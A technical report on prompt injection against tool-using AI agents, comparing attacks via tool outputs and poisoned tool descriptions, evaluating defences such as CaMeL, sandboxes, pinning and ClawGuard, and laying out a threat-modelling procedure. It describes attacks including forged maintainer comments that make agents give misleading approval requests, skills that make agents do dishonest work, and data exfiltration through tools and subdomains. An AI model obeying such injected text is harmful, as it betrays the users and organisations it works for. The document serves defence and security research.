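| Model | Text in the tool's output | Same text in the description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| Ministral-3B | 16.6% | 19.7% |
| Mistral-Small | 32.0% | 33.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3% | 6.7% |
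| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 48.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Mistral-Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |

The two routes had similar average success rates, 37.5 percent through tool outputs and 31.5 percent through tool descriptions, but the models ranked differently on each. Gemini-3-Flash was the second most resistant model to injections in outputs and the least resistant to those in descriptions, while GPT-4.1 went from second worst to third best. Between the two routes, 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models (44.9 percent) swapped order, and the share within each suite ranged from 38.5 to 57.7 percent. About half would swap if the two rankings were unrelated. A developer who chose a model for its resistance to injections in tool outputs would therefore know almost nothing about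 how it handles poisoned descriptions.

For most models, testing only attacks through tool outputs missed little of the risk. Sakib and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate through outputs with its rate through whichever route was worse. The difference averaged 9.1 percentage points, but the median was only 1.4, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash account for most of the average. Those two were also the only models that looked safe on outputs, with success rates under 10 percent. GPT-5.4 did not obey once in 403 attempts through outputs. By the rule of 3/n, its true rate would be below about 0.7 percent, but only for attacks that arrive through outputs.

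One likely explanation is that models learn in training to trust some roles more than others. A model that has learned this well will distrust text in a tool's output but may follow the same text in a tool's definition, which arrives with the system prompt. This explanation fits the results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash but not GPT-4.1, which did the opposite, and the experiment did not test for causes.

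The comparison is also uneven, even though the text was identical. The text demanded a step before the tool ran, which makes sense in a description, but an agent sees the tool's output only after the tool has run. As in Rashidi's experiment, an agent that never called the attacker's tool never saw the text in its output, so some of the rates may be low because agents didn't see the attack. Sakib and colleagues used one main attack text and acknowledge that other texts might give different results.

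A smaller test, with four models and four new scenarios, gave mixed support. Gemini-3-Flash again resisted instructions injected in tool outputs but obeyed those in descriptions, this time in 0 percent of runs for outputs and 100 percent for descriptions. GPT-4.1 was again weaker on outputs. But Llama-3.3-70B, which had almost always resisted injected descriptions in the main test, obeyed them in 75 percent of runs and injected outputs in only 25 percent. A model's weaker route can therefore change with the setting. Within AgentDojo it was fairly stable, and a model's weaker route in three suites predicted its weaker route in the fourth 76.9 percent of the time. Knowing which company made the model did not help predict it. Developers therefore have to test each model on both routes, preferably with the tools it will use.

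### Defences that work on only one route

Sakib and colleagues also tested three of AgentDojo's defences, using three models and only the banking tasks:

| Defence | Attacks through outputs | Attacks through descriptions | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

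Repeating the user's request nearly halved the success of attacks through tool outputs but did not reduce the success of attacks through tool descriptions. Spotlighting made little difference to either. Both defences act on what a tool returns, but the description is in the context before the tool returns anything. Hu and colleagues found much the same with their logging attack. Repeating the user's request lowered its success rate against GPT-4o only from 62.6 to 59.6 percent.

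The tool filter withholds tool definitions from the model, so it can keep out a poisoned description. It stopped every attack by both routes, but the agents completed fewer than half as many user tasks, presumably because the filter often removed tools they needed. It might do worse against a tool that appears necessary, as a similar filter did in Li and colleagues' tests.

Scanning tool descriptions for suspicious text is harder than scanning web pages, because honest descriptions also contain instructions telling the model when and how to call the tool. One detector that Hu and colleagues tried flagged 91 of 100 poisoned descriptions, but also 136 of 159 harmless ones. Another, DataSentinel, classified all 100 poisoned descriptions as safe. GPT-4o, acting as a reviewer, rejected only 11 percent of them. Hu and colleagues conclude that the host should also check the resulting call, for instance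 by requiring separate permission before data from one server goes to another, but they did not test this.

### How common poisoned tools are

Ox Security, a security software vendor, analysed 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22 percent of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious, and code that runs on installation or import in 16 percent. Among flagged agent skills, 26 percent contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, none contained code that runs on installation or import, and 44 percent contained instructions to send data out.

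These are shares of the components that Ox flagged, so they don't mean that a fifth of all MCP servers are poisoned. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't say how many components Ox flagged, so readers can't work out from its article how common the attack is. Ox also has a commercial interest in the threat it describes. Its figures are more useful for comparing kinds of attack. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss the suspicious skills that rely only on their text.

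An earlier scan, described in northecho-dev's *The MCP Threat Model Has a Blind Spot. 1,139 Servers Prove It* (2026), checked 1,139 MCP servers in March and found no malicious instructions in their tool descriptions. This is weak evidence that the attack was absent, because the report names no author and a scanner can miss poisoned text that looks like ordinary documentation. It is still a reason to doubt that poisoned servers were widespread then.

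Ox's figures also suggest that attackers may not usually change a tool after approval. Of the malicious components, 82 percent were already malicious in the first version Ox observed. Comparing each new description with the approved one would catch the attack in Microsoft's scenario, but a company would have no clean version of these components to compare against, so somebody has to read the first description before the agent does.

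## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Reading a tool's description before the agent loads it will prevent some attacks, and training and filters will prevent more. Some attacks will still succeed, so a developer has to plan for a session in which the model writes the calls an attacker wants. The damage then depends on which tools the agent has, where they run, and whether any code checks a call before it executes. Restricting any of these will sometimes block calls the user wants too.

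### Narrow schemas, with the check in code

A shell tool typically takes one argument, which can be any command. If an agent only ever needs to run a project's tests, the developer can give it this tool instead:

```json
{
  "name": "run_tests",
  "description": "Run one of the project's test suites.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "suite": { "type": "string", "enum": ["unit", "integration"] }
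    },
    "required": ["suite"]
  }
}
```

The program stores the two commands and runs whichever one the model picks. Injected text might make the agent run the tests needlessly, but nothing the model writes becomes part of a command. Similarly, a developer can replace a tool that accepts any database query with one that takes an order number and returns the order's status.

The code behind the tool has to reject values outside these limits, because the schema doesn't enforce them by itself. Without strict mode, a model can write a value that isn't on the list, and an MCP server may receive calls from a program that doesn't use a model. The code also has to check things a schema can't express, such as whether an order belongs to the customer asking. A schema can require a path to start with the project's folder, but in RoguePilot a link inside the folder led to a file outside it, so the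 code has to follow links and check where they end.

Security rules are also easier to write for narrow tools. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, discusses GitHub's MCP server, which uses the same tool to read files from public and private repositories. A rule based only on the tool's name can't separate calls that reach private data from calls that don't. Among other remedies, Ntousakis proposes splitting the tool in two so that a rule can block the private version. The public version would then have to block access to private repositories, in case a hijacked model calls it instead.

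Narrow tools cover only the operations their developer planned for, so they suit a customer service agent with a dozen fixed operations but not a coding agent, because nobody can list in advance every command a programmer will need. An attacker can also misuse a tool within its limits. A refund tool capped at 50 euros can still pay a thief 50 euros, and the test tool above will run any code a stranger's pull request adds to the tests.

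### Fewer tools, with fixed definitions

The program can leave out any tool that the current task doesn't need and reject calls to it. An agent that summarizes invoices then has no payment tool to misuse. The program has to choose the tools before the agent reads untrusted content, or injected text could influence the choice.

In Sakib and colleagues' test, agents with an automatic tool filter completed far fewer tasks, probably because the filter removed tools the tasks needed. For a recurring job, such as sorting bug reports every night, a person can pick the tools once instead. Either way, an agent needs certain tools to do its task, and these may be the ones the attacker wants, such as the tool an email agent uses to send replies.

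Pinning catches a description that changes after approval, as in Microsoft's supplier scenario. On approval, the host stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the tool's full definition, including its argument names and default values. The host computes the hash again each time it loads the tool list. Any change to the definition, even a reworded description, alters the hash, and the host then withholds the tool until someone has reviewed the new text.

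Pinning doesn't help if the definition was malicious from the start, as most of the malicious components in Ox Security's study were. The code on a remote server can also change while the definition stays the same. Even an honest developer's description can leave something out. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file-writing tool whose description doesn't mention that it also reports the size of each write to a metrics service. Pinning also requires someone to review every legitimate update.

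### File and network limits around the shell

A sandbox restricts which files a program can read or change and which network addresses it can contact. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces the restrictions, so they apply regardless of what the model has read. Developers often put one sandbox around a whole tool server, with the same rules for every task.

Adam and colleagues tested this arrangement against their own system, which analyses a tool's source code to list its effects, such as writing files or contacting the network. The tool's developer puts a small sandbox around each effect, and the user's program sends the limits for that sandbox with every call. The analysis also checks that the developer used the sandboxes correctly.

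The researchers recorded sessions in which Claude Haiku models used an MCP server for programmers, then replayed them with different protections. Each of the three scenarios had a version that did what the user wanted and a version with an unwanted effect:

| Protection | File saved in the wrong folder | Undisclosed usage reports | API key published on GitHub | Wanted actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
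| None | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | None |
| One sandbox around the server | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed | An edit to the user's shell settings |
| Code analysis alone | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | All file writes in the first scenario |
| Code analysis and a sandbox for each effect | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | None |

The single sandbox could not distinguish project files that contained an API key from those that did not. Blocking all network access would have protected the key but also prevented the user from publishing anything.

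Three scenarios show that the combined approach can work, but not how often it would. The prototype also relied on something else to supply the right policy for each call, which may be the hardest part. It analyses only tools written in Rust, whereas many MCP servers use Python or JavaScript, which are harder to analyse reliably. For a tool on someone else's server, the user would also need proof that the server runs the code the prototype analysed.

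**Permitted destinations.** A sandbox can limit an agent to a list of approved network addresses. Rahman and Kim point out that this stops exfiltration to other addresses however the attacker words the injection, because the check doesn't depend on the content. It also blocks legitimate traffic to unlisted addresses.

An approved address can still be dangerous. In Claude Cowork, for example, an attacker could use Anthropic's own file service. Adam and colleagues note that one domain can cover different actions, such as reading a social media post and publishing one. A stricter proxy, a program that relays the agent's network traffic, could allow reading and block publishing, but the developer would have to know how each site works. Even a request that only reads a page can carry stolen data in its URL.

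**Credentials.** In Guan's attacks, the agents could reveal keys because they had access to them. A developer can instead give the keys to a separate program outside the sandbox. The agent sends its requests without a key, and the program checks each one, adds the key and forwards it. This keeps the agent from revealing the keys only if the separation is complete, and GitHub's separation for Copilot was incomplete.

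Short-lived credentials limit the damage if a key leaks anyway. A token that expires after ten minutes is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day, though a program watching the log could use it immediately. Neither measure stops a hijacked agent from misusing its access during the session, because the separate program also adds the key to requests the agent makes for the attacker. The key therefore needs narrow permissions, such as access to only one repository. These restrictions take developers more work to set up, and a long task may fail when its token expires.

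### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Users often want an agent to read private documents and contact other people in the same task, and a sandbox that prevented either would make that task impossible. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing such work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted content. A reading model processes that content and has no tools. The planner receives only the name of the reader's result, such as `summary_1`, and can have the surrounding program show the result to the user without reading it itself.

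CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) fixes a weakness in this design. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested, and some meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. An attacker who can edit the notes can't make the planner call another tool, but can change the address that the reader finds, and the agent will send the document there (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

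CaMeL's planner writes a short program for the whole task before either model reads the notes. In simplified form, the program could be:

```python
notes = read_file("meeting-notes.txt")
title = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
send_email(to=address, attachment=open_file(title))
```

An interpreter written for CaMeL runs this program and tracks where each value came from:

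1. It stores the file's text in `notes`, with labels that record its source and who may read it. The planner never sees the text.
2. The reader extracts the title and address. Both values inherit the labels of `notes`, because the reader derived them from it.
3. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the policy allows only trusted recipients, the interpreter refuses this address or asks the user to approve it.

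The notes can still influence the values in the program and, if the planner wrote several branches, which one it takes, but they can't add a step. The reader can also be a small model on the user's computer, so that the company that runs the planner doesn't receive the documents.

#### Security and usefulness in later tests

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a later test of CaMeL's strictest form on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the competing system. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL for the test, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

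*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar figure for usefulness and a harder test of security. In these attacks, the injected text contains no instructions to the agent. It forges information that the agent relies on, for instance by making a stranger's comment look like a project maintainer's. The agent then continues with the user's task on the basis of the false information. On AgentDojo with GPT-5.2, ordinary injections succeeded only 0.2 percent of the time without any added defence, but forged data succeeded 49.1 percent of the time:

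| Defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

Random field names are a simple defence to add because the program only has to put a few unpredictable characters in the field names of a tool's output. An attacker who knows the format still can't forge a matching field without guessing those characters. Like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, the characters are secret and easy to replace. They don't help when the agent adds up a whole list, because the agent may count a forged entry even though its field names are wrong.

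CaMeL needs its policies to stop attacks that forge data. Without them, 25 percent of these attacks succeeded, because the attacker could still mislead the reader. In CaMeL's normal mode, which has policies, 23.1 percent succeeded. The researchers traced these failures to a bug that dropped the labels from values the reader had extracted.

Part of the loss in usefulness comes from planning before seeing any data. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without policies on 112 workplace tasks that an agent divided among specialized agents. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models may be better at writing a plan that works without seeing the results of each step.

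CaMeL's planner has to write the code that handles a tool's output before it sees that output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the output format to every tool description. CaMeL therefore needs more detailed schemas than an ordinary agent, and a developer who kept descriptions vague to confuse attackers would also confuse the planner.

Policies reduce usefulness further. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning them on halves the number of tasks CaMeL completes in AgentDojo's banking suite. Better models may not recover this loss, because a policy against sending data to unknown addresses applies no matter how good the plan is.

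Some tasks also can't be planned in advance, such as fixing whatever bug an issue describes. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper that recommends accepting this trade-off by using designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

#### Gaps in the guarantee

CaMeL's protection depends on labels following the data everywhere, and Garby and colleagues found two gaps in this tracking. The first occurs when a program changes a variable only under a secret condition. For example, a variable might start as "rich" and change to "not rich" if an account balance is below some amount. CaMeL marks the variable as secret if the program changes it, but otherwise still treats it as public, even though the unchanged value reveals that the balance is at least that amount. The second gap is in the code that reruns a failed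 program. Whether a policy stopped an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

The researchers built an alternative in which every operation passes labels on and used a proof checker to verify its security theorems. On the banking suite, an agent built this way completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The result is promising, but it covers only one of AgentDojo's four suites.

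The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues had a coordinating agent fetch information about job applicants from one agent and pass a summary to another for delivery on Slack. An injection in the applicant database ended up in the summary. It never reached the coordinating agent's planner, but the delivery agent received the summary as part of its user's instructions and emailed the data to the attacker. The researchers fixed this by giving agents a separate channel for untrusted data, which the receiving agent's planner can't read.

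In the larger test, based on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channel. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show what CaMeL adds for that model. The researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work against it.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are also a problem, because the attacker may control what the reading model sees. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design for such agents, using about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Some visual attacks still worked, including one that got past a check by a second model. Adding that check raised token use to about 6.6 times the original. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL trusts the user's first message, so a user who pastes in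 a stranger's text may pass an attacker's instructions to the planner.

### Labelling MCP tools instead of data

SAMOS, Ntousakis's system, also controls where information can go, but doesn't require a new kind of agent. It runs in a gateway, a program that relays every call between an agent and its MCP servers. CaMeL labels each value, but in SAMOS the developer or administrator labels each tool, marking what it reads and what it writes as high or low in confidentiality. The gateway tracks the session's confidentiality level as the agent uses the tools.

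Ntousakis tried it on an attack against GitHub's MCP server, in which an issue in a public repository contains instructions for the agent to collect information from private ones. Reading the issue marks the session as public, and the gateway then blocks the agent from opening a private repository, even if the model is completely hijacked.

The same rule would stop an honest user who wanted the agent to fix a public bug using code from a private repository. For work that mixes the two levels, Ntousakis suggests handling the public part in a separate session with another agent. A single confidentiality label also can't show that an email inbox is both confidential and full of strangers' messages. People have to set the labels by hand, and a wrong label could let an attack through. The thesis reports only this one case, with no success rates or measurement of how many ordinary tasks still work.

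SAMOS assumes that tools behave as described. To limit those that don't, Ntousakis recommends also recording which files, programs and network addresses each tool needs, and running the tool with access to nothing else. A calculator would have no network access, so if a poisoned one on the user's machine received a private key as an argument, it couldn't send the key to anyone.

### Deriving the rules from the user's request

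Somebody has to write the policies for CaMeL and the labels for SAMOS. ClawGuard, a defence for OpenClaw agents, has the agent's own model write most of its rules. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, are a different group from the one that built LivePI. Their system works in four steps:

1. Before the agent calls any tool, the model reads the user's request and lists the commands, folders and websites the task needs.
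2. The user reviews the list and can change it. A fixed set of rules, such as a ban on reading stored credentials, always takes priority.
3. A program compares each tool call with the rules and allows it, blocks it or, if no rule covers it, asks the user.
4. The program also removes text that looks like a password or access key from the arguments and results.

If a user wants a summary of three blog posts saved to a folder, the model writes rules for the task before the agent reads the posts. These rules allow fetching from that blog and writing to that folder, and forbid shell commands. If a post tells the agent to upload the user's private key, the upload call breaks both a task rule and a fixed rule. Text in the posts can't influence the task rules because the model has already written them. Protecting the rules from poisoned tools in the same way would require keeping the tools' descriptions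 out of the model's context while it writes the rules.

ClawGuard has a model judge each skill before its first use and again whenever its content changes, which combines review with a form of pinning.

The researchers tested ClawGuard with five models. Injections in web pages and files rarely worked on these models even without it, so the larger gains came from attacks through skills and MCP tools:

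| Benchmark | Attacks stopped without ClawGuard | Attacks stopped with ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-Inject (malicious skills) | 56.7% | 86.7% |
| MCPTox (poisoned MCP tools) | 62.1% | 89.5% |
| MCP Security Bench (attacks through MCP) | 75.9% | 94.2% |

Six of the attacks through skills worked on GPT-5.4 despite ClawGuard, and none of them needed a forbidden call. One skill told the agent to give environmentally friendly websites a high score without reviewing them, and another had it delete paragraphs containing certain political words. The agent stayed within its permitted tools and folders but did the user's work dishonestly. Access rules can't prevent this because they don't check the quality of an answer or an edit.

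ClawGuard preserved 87.4 percent of the agents' original task completion when it rejected every call that needed approval, and 95.1 percent when it allowed up to three approvals per task. The loss was largest on web tasks, where it preserved 78.5 percent without approvals, because those tasks involve many different sites. Token use rose by about 5 percent.

The security tests used only the setting that rejects every request for approval. The 95.1 percent figure therefore describes a more permissive system than the one in the table, and the paper doesn't measure how many attacks would succeed if a real user answered the requests. Weaker models also write less precise rules. In a test with suspicious skills from a public site, some of them wrongly treated harmful actions as part of the task.

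### Asking the user to approve

An approval request lets the user stop a call that the rules couldn't classify. It works best when the problem is easy to see, such as an unfamiliar payment recipient. Developers can also use it to loosen a rule that would otherwise block legitimate work, as CaMeL does when it asks the user about an unknown address.

Frequent approval requests weaken this protection. Willison, discussing CaMeL's warning about user fatigue, describes people who are asked so often that they start saying yes to everything. Adam and colleagues make the same objection to agents that ask before every effect. In Anthropic's test, few participants refused even a clearly dangerous command. Three requests per task, as in ClawGuard's more permissive setting, could add up to dozens in a working day.

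Even an attentive user can be misled by an approval request that is false or incomplete. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* found this in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which all ask by default before running shell commands. After the attacker forged a maintainer's comment, the agents explained that the maintainer had recommended the command, so a careful user would probably approve it. Claude's browser extension asked before clicking but didn't say what it would click. An automatic checker in the same study referred 14 of 108 attacks to a person and gave the right reason only once.

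A developer can avoid some of these problems by having the program write the approval request from the tool call itself. For an email, the request can show the recipient's address, where that address came from if the system tracks it, and the attachments. "This address came from a web page" gives the user a fact to check, whereas the model's explanation may repeat what the attacker wrote. The program should still enforce some limits without asking, so that a tired user can't approve an upload of the company's keys.

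## Writing a threat model that assumes the schemas are public

Each of these safeguards takes work to build or blocks something a user wants, and a threat model helps developers decide where to use each one. Developers of a widely used agent have to assume that attackers know the tool schemas. A company with a private agent could assume they don't, but an unnoticed leak would then make its threat model wrong.

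### What the assumption changes

The attacker now knows the name, description and arguments of every tool, including any that only one customer uses. Dong and colleagues assume almost as much in their threat model, where the attacker knows or can infer the purpose of the agent's workflow and which fields its tools have. OWASP moved in the same direction in 2026, when it renamed one of its ten main risks from "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure". Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the category now covers any context not meant for users that an attacker can read back, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists tool schemas among the examples.

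A threat model that assumes the schemas are public has to list more harmful calls. A developer who relies on secrecy may leave out a call, assuming no outsider would think of it. Without that secrecy, the developer has to write down the worst value each tool argument accepts, as if the attacker could call the tool directly. The developer should check these values against the tool's code as well as its description.

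The developer then needs two sets of tests. In the first, a script sends every harmful call straight to the program, without the model. If the program accepts a call, only the model's judgement can stop an attacker from using it, so the developer should mark that call. The second set goes through the model. It should include attack text that names the tools exactly and text that describes the request in ordinary words, since neither kind reliably works better.

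Alerts on failed tool calls are also less useful when attackers know the schemas. David C recommends watching for these failures because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and the failed attempts may reveal it early. An attacker who has the schemas can refine the attack on an imitation of the agent instead, where the defender won't see the failures. The alerts are still worth having, but a log without failed calls is weaker evidence that nobody is attempting an attack.

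If someone publishes the schemas, the company doesn't need to redesign its tools or replace its keys, unless the text contains a key. It should check the text for secrets and for signs of software with known flaws. It should also find out how the schemas got out. If the agent copied them into a call to an outsider's tool, it may have sent users' data the same way, which would be a much more serious leak.

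The rest of the threat model stays the same, including the company's assets and the places where strangers' text enters the agent. An attacker still needs the model to write the call and the program to carry it out. Credentials, private files and users' conversations remain secret, and the developer should record what protects them.

### The procedure

The first four steps build on the worksheet in UT Austin's classroom exercise, which has boxes for the source, the asset, the sink and the plausible failure:

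1. List the assets, with the cost of losing each one and whether anyone could undo the loss.
2. List the sources. Include tool descriptions from outside servers and any stored memory that strangers' text may have shaped.
3. List the sinks, with the worst call that each one accepts.
4. Pair every source with every sink and describe the failure in a sentence.
5. For each pair, remove the source, narrow the sink or require approval, and name the code that enforces the limit.
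6. Run both sets of tests.
7. Decide in advance who can stop the agent and which credentials they will cancel. Repeat the procedure when a tool, a model or a permission changes.

Step 5 calls for code because an instruction to the model is too weak to close a pair. In Dong and colleagues' tests, models disclosed protected details in 66.7 percent of sessions under the weakest privacy policy and 26.7 percent under the strictest. Under the strictest policy, the two DeepSeek models disclosed none of these details, but the three Claude models disclosed some in 8 of 18 sessions.

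### A release assistant

Suppose a software company develops its product in a public repository and keeps other code in private ones. Its agent reads new issues, checks whether someone has fixed the reported bugs, runs the tests, replies to the people who filed the issues and releases new versions. The machine it runs on holds a deploy credential. The agent has six tools:

| Tool | Arguments | Can outsiders write what it returns? | Worst call it accepts |
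|---|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` | Issue number | Yes, anyone can file an issue | Harmless by itself |
| `fetch_url` | Web address | Yes, on almost any web page | A request with private data in the address |
| `read_file` | Path | Yes, in files that outsiders contributed | Harmless until something sends the contents out |
| `run_shell` | Command | Only through the same pages and files | Any command, including one that uses the deploy credential |
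| `post_comment` | Issue number, text | No | Private text on a public page |
| `deploy` | Version | No | A sabotaged version for every customer |

The agent has three sources (issues, web pages and repository files) and four sinks (`fetch_url`, `run_shell`, `post_comment` and `deploy`), which gives 12 pairs. The failure in each pair depends mostly on the sink, because any source can contain the same malicious instructions. The sources differ more in how easily an attacker can write to them. Filing an issue takes a minute, while a contributed file normally has to pass a maintainer's review before the agent reads it, unless the agent also reads unreviewed changes.

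The company then makes three changes:

| Change | Sources left | Unattended sinks left | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| `fetch_url` reaches only hosts the company controls | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| `run_tests`, in a sandbox without network or credentials, replaces `run_shell` | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| `deploy` waits for a person's approval | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The first change removes web pages as a source and web requests as a sink, but only if the company has checked its hosts. A customer forum on one of them would let strangers' text back in, and a service that forwards requests elsewhere would let data out again. The list should also contain exact host names, because Trail of Bits got data past a list of approved sites by putting it into the names of subdomains that didn't exist. Someone watching the unencrypted DNS lookups could then read the data.

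With this change, the agent can no longer read public documentation. Trail of Bits proposes a looser rule for browsers, based on where the text in the conversation came from. An agent that has read nothing may request any page. After it reads from one site, it may contact only that site. After it reads from a second, it may contact none, because nobody can tell which site influenced the model. The release assistant would gain little from this rule, since it starts by reading an issue and then opens files, which the rule counts as separate origins. The assistant would need a separate session for looking things up.

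The second change matters more than its two pairs suggest. If the company had only put `deploy` behind approval, the agent could still have released software through the shell, using the credential on its machine. So the company should restrict the shell first.

When the program asks for approval, it should show the approver which changes the release contains and who wrote them, and the approval should apply only to that exact code. If someone adds a change afterwards, the program has to ask again.

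### What the two remaining pairs can still do

The agent still reads issues and repository files, and still posts comments without asking. If `read_file` can open the private repositories, an attacker can request a private file in an issue, and the agent may publish it in its reply. Levi demonstrated this attack on GitHub's own workflows. Restricting `read_file` to the public repository prevents it, as long as the working folder contains no secrets. The count is two with or without this restriction.

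David C passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The restricted agent nearly satisfies this rule, since a stranger who files an issue can already read the public repository and comment on it. But the agent comments in the company's name, which the stranger can't do, so an injection could make it tell customers to install a malicious package as a fix.

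UT Austin's slides recommend asking for approval before every pull request comment, push and deployment. If the company did the same for comments on issues, it would bring the count to zero. But an assistant that answers dozens of issues a day would send as many requests, and the person approving them would soon stop reading them. The company could instead let the model choose from a few fixed replies, such as "fixed in version" followed by a number that the program supplies. An attacker could still get the wrong reply posted but could not put a file or a link in it, though people who file issues would get less helpful answers.

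`run_tests` still executes outsiders' code. The sandbox stops that code from reaching the network or the deploy credential, but the code can read anything else in the sandbox and print it in the test results. Those results go into the model's context, and the agent may then post them, so the sandbox should contain only public code. An outsider's tests can also pass when the software is broken, which might mislead the person who approves the release. If the tests run in the folder from which the company builds its releases, they could alter the release itself, so they should run in a copy that the program deletes afterwards.

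The number of pairs depends partly on how the developer divides up the tools. If the company splits `post_comment` into one tool for issues and another for pull requests, the count doubles to four, although the agent can do exactly what it did before. A comment about a bug and a comment containing customer records also count as the same sink. Dong and colleagues similarly note that permission to call a tool doesn't include permission to send any given piece of data through it. The developer should therefore also record which data each sink may carry.

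A count of unattended pairs can be misleading, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an injection gets a false comment posted once a month, and each one costs 200 euros to clean up, or 2,400 euros a year. Suppose also that a sabotaged release gets past the approver once in 50 years and costs 5 million euros, or 100,000 euros a year on average. The expected loss from releases is about forty times larger, yet they don't appear in the count. Nobody has good figures for these probabilities, but even a rough guess would be enough to justify spending the company's next week on the approval step before the comments.

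### The same agent with secret schemas

Now suppose that the company has never published its schemas, and nobody has extracted them:

| Part of the threat model | Public schemas | Secret schemas |
|---|---|---|
| Assets, sources and sinks | As above | The same |
| Pairs before and after the changes | 12 and 2 | 12 and 2 |
| Attacker's knowledge | All six tools and their arguments | The agent visibly reads issues and posts comments; the attacker has to guess the rest |
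| Likelihood of an attack through comments | Unknown | About the same, since a plain request needs no tool names |
| Likelihood of an attack on `deploy` | Unknown | Perhaps lower, if outsiders don't know that the agent releases software |
| A log without failed calls | Reassures little, because attackers can practise elsewhere | Reassures somewhat more |
| Response to a leak | Check the text for secrets and find the route | The same, plus a review of every decision that relied on secrecy |

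The company would make the same three changes in both cases. Secrecy changes its estimates of likelihood, and these were guesses to begin with.

Assuming the schemas are secret matters more when it leads the company to overlook something. Suppose `deploy` had a second argument, `skip_checks`, which a programmer added for emergencies. If the company considered its schemas secret, it might decide that no outsider would ever ask for that argument. If it followed the procedure, it would find the argument in the third step, when identifying the worst call that `deploy` accepts, and would probably remove the model's access to it.

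### Comparison with official guidance

The published guidance agrees with most of this procedure and covers some risks that it misses.

OWASP (2025) published a separate list of the ten main risks for agents in December 2025. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes the categories. The first three are goal hijacking through malicious content, misuse of legitimate tools, and abuse of the identity and access an agent has inherited, which correspond roughly to sources, sinks and credentials. The list helps a company find things it forgot to write down, but unlike the pairs, it doesn't show which of the company's tools are risky in combination.

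The release assistant's threat model has a gap in the fourth category, supply chain vulnerabilities. The product depends on third-party packages, which none of the three sources includes. A malicious package could contain instructions in its documentation or run code during the tests, and the company would ship it to customers with the next release. Adding packages as a source would raise the number of starting pairs from 12 to 16.

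Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* also describes OWASP's principle of "least agency", which is to give agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Applying it here means asking, before any pairing, whether the assistant needs to release software at all. It could prepare each release and leave a person to publish it.

Six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance in May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend threat modelling with up-to-date lists of attacks, such as OWASP's and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Three of their recommendations improve on the pair method:

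- **Rating the actions.** Organizations should classify each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether anyone can reverse it. This supplies what a count leaves out, and would put `deploy` far above `post_comment`.
- **Deciding on approval.** The system's designers or operators should decide when an action needs a person's approval, never the agent. An argument that let the model decide would break this rule even if outsiders never saw it.
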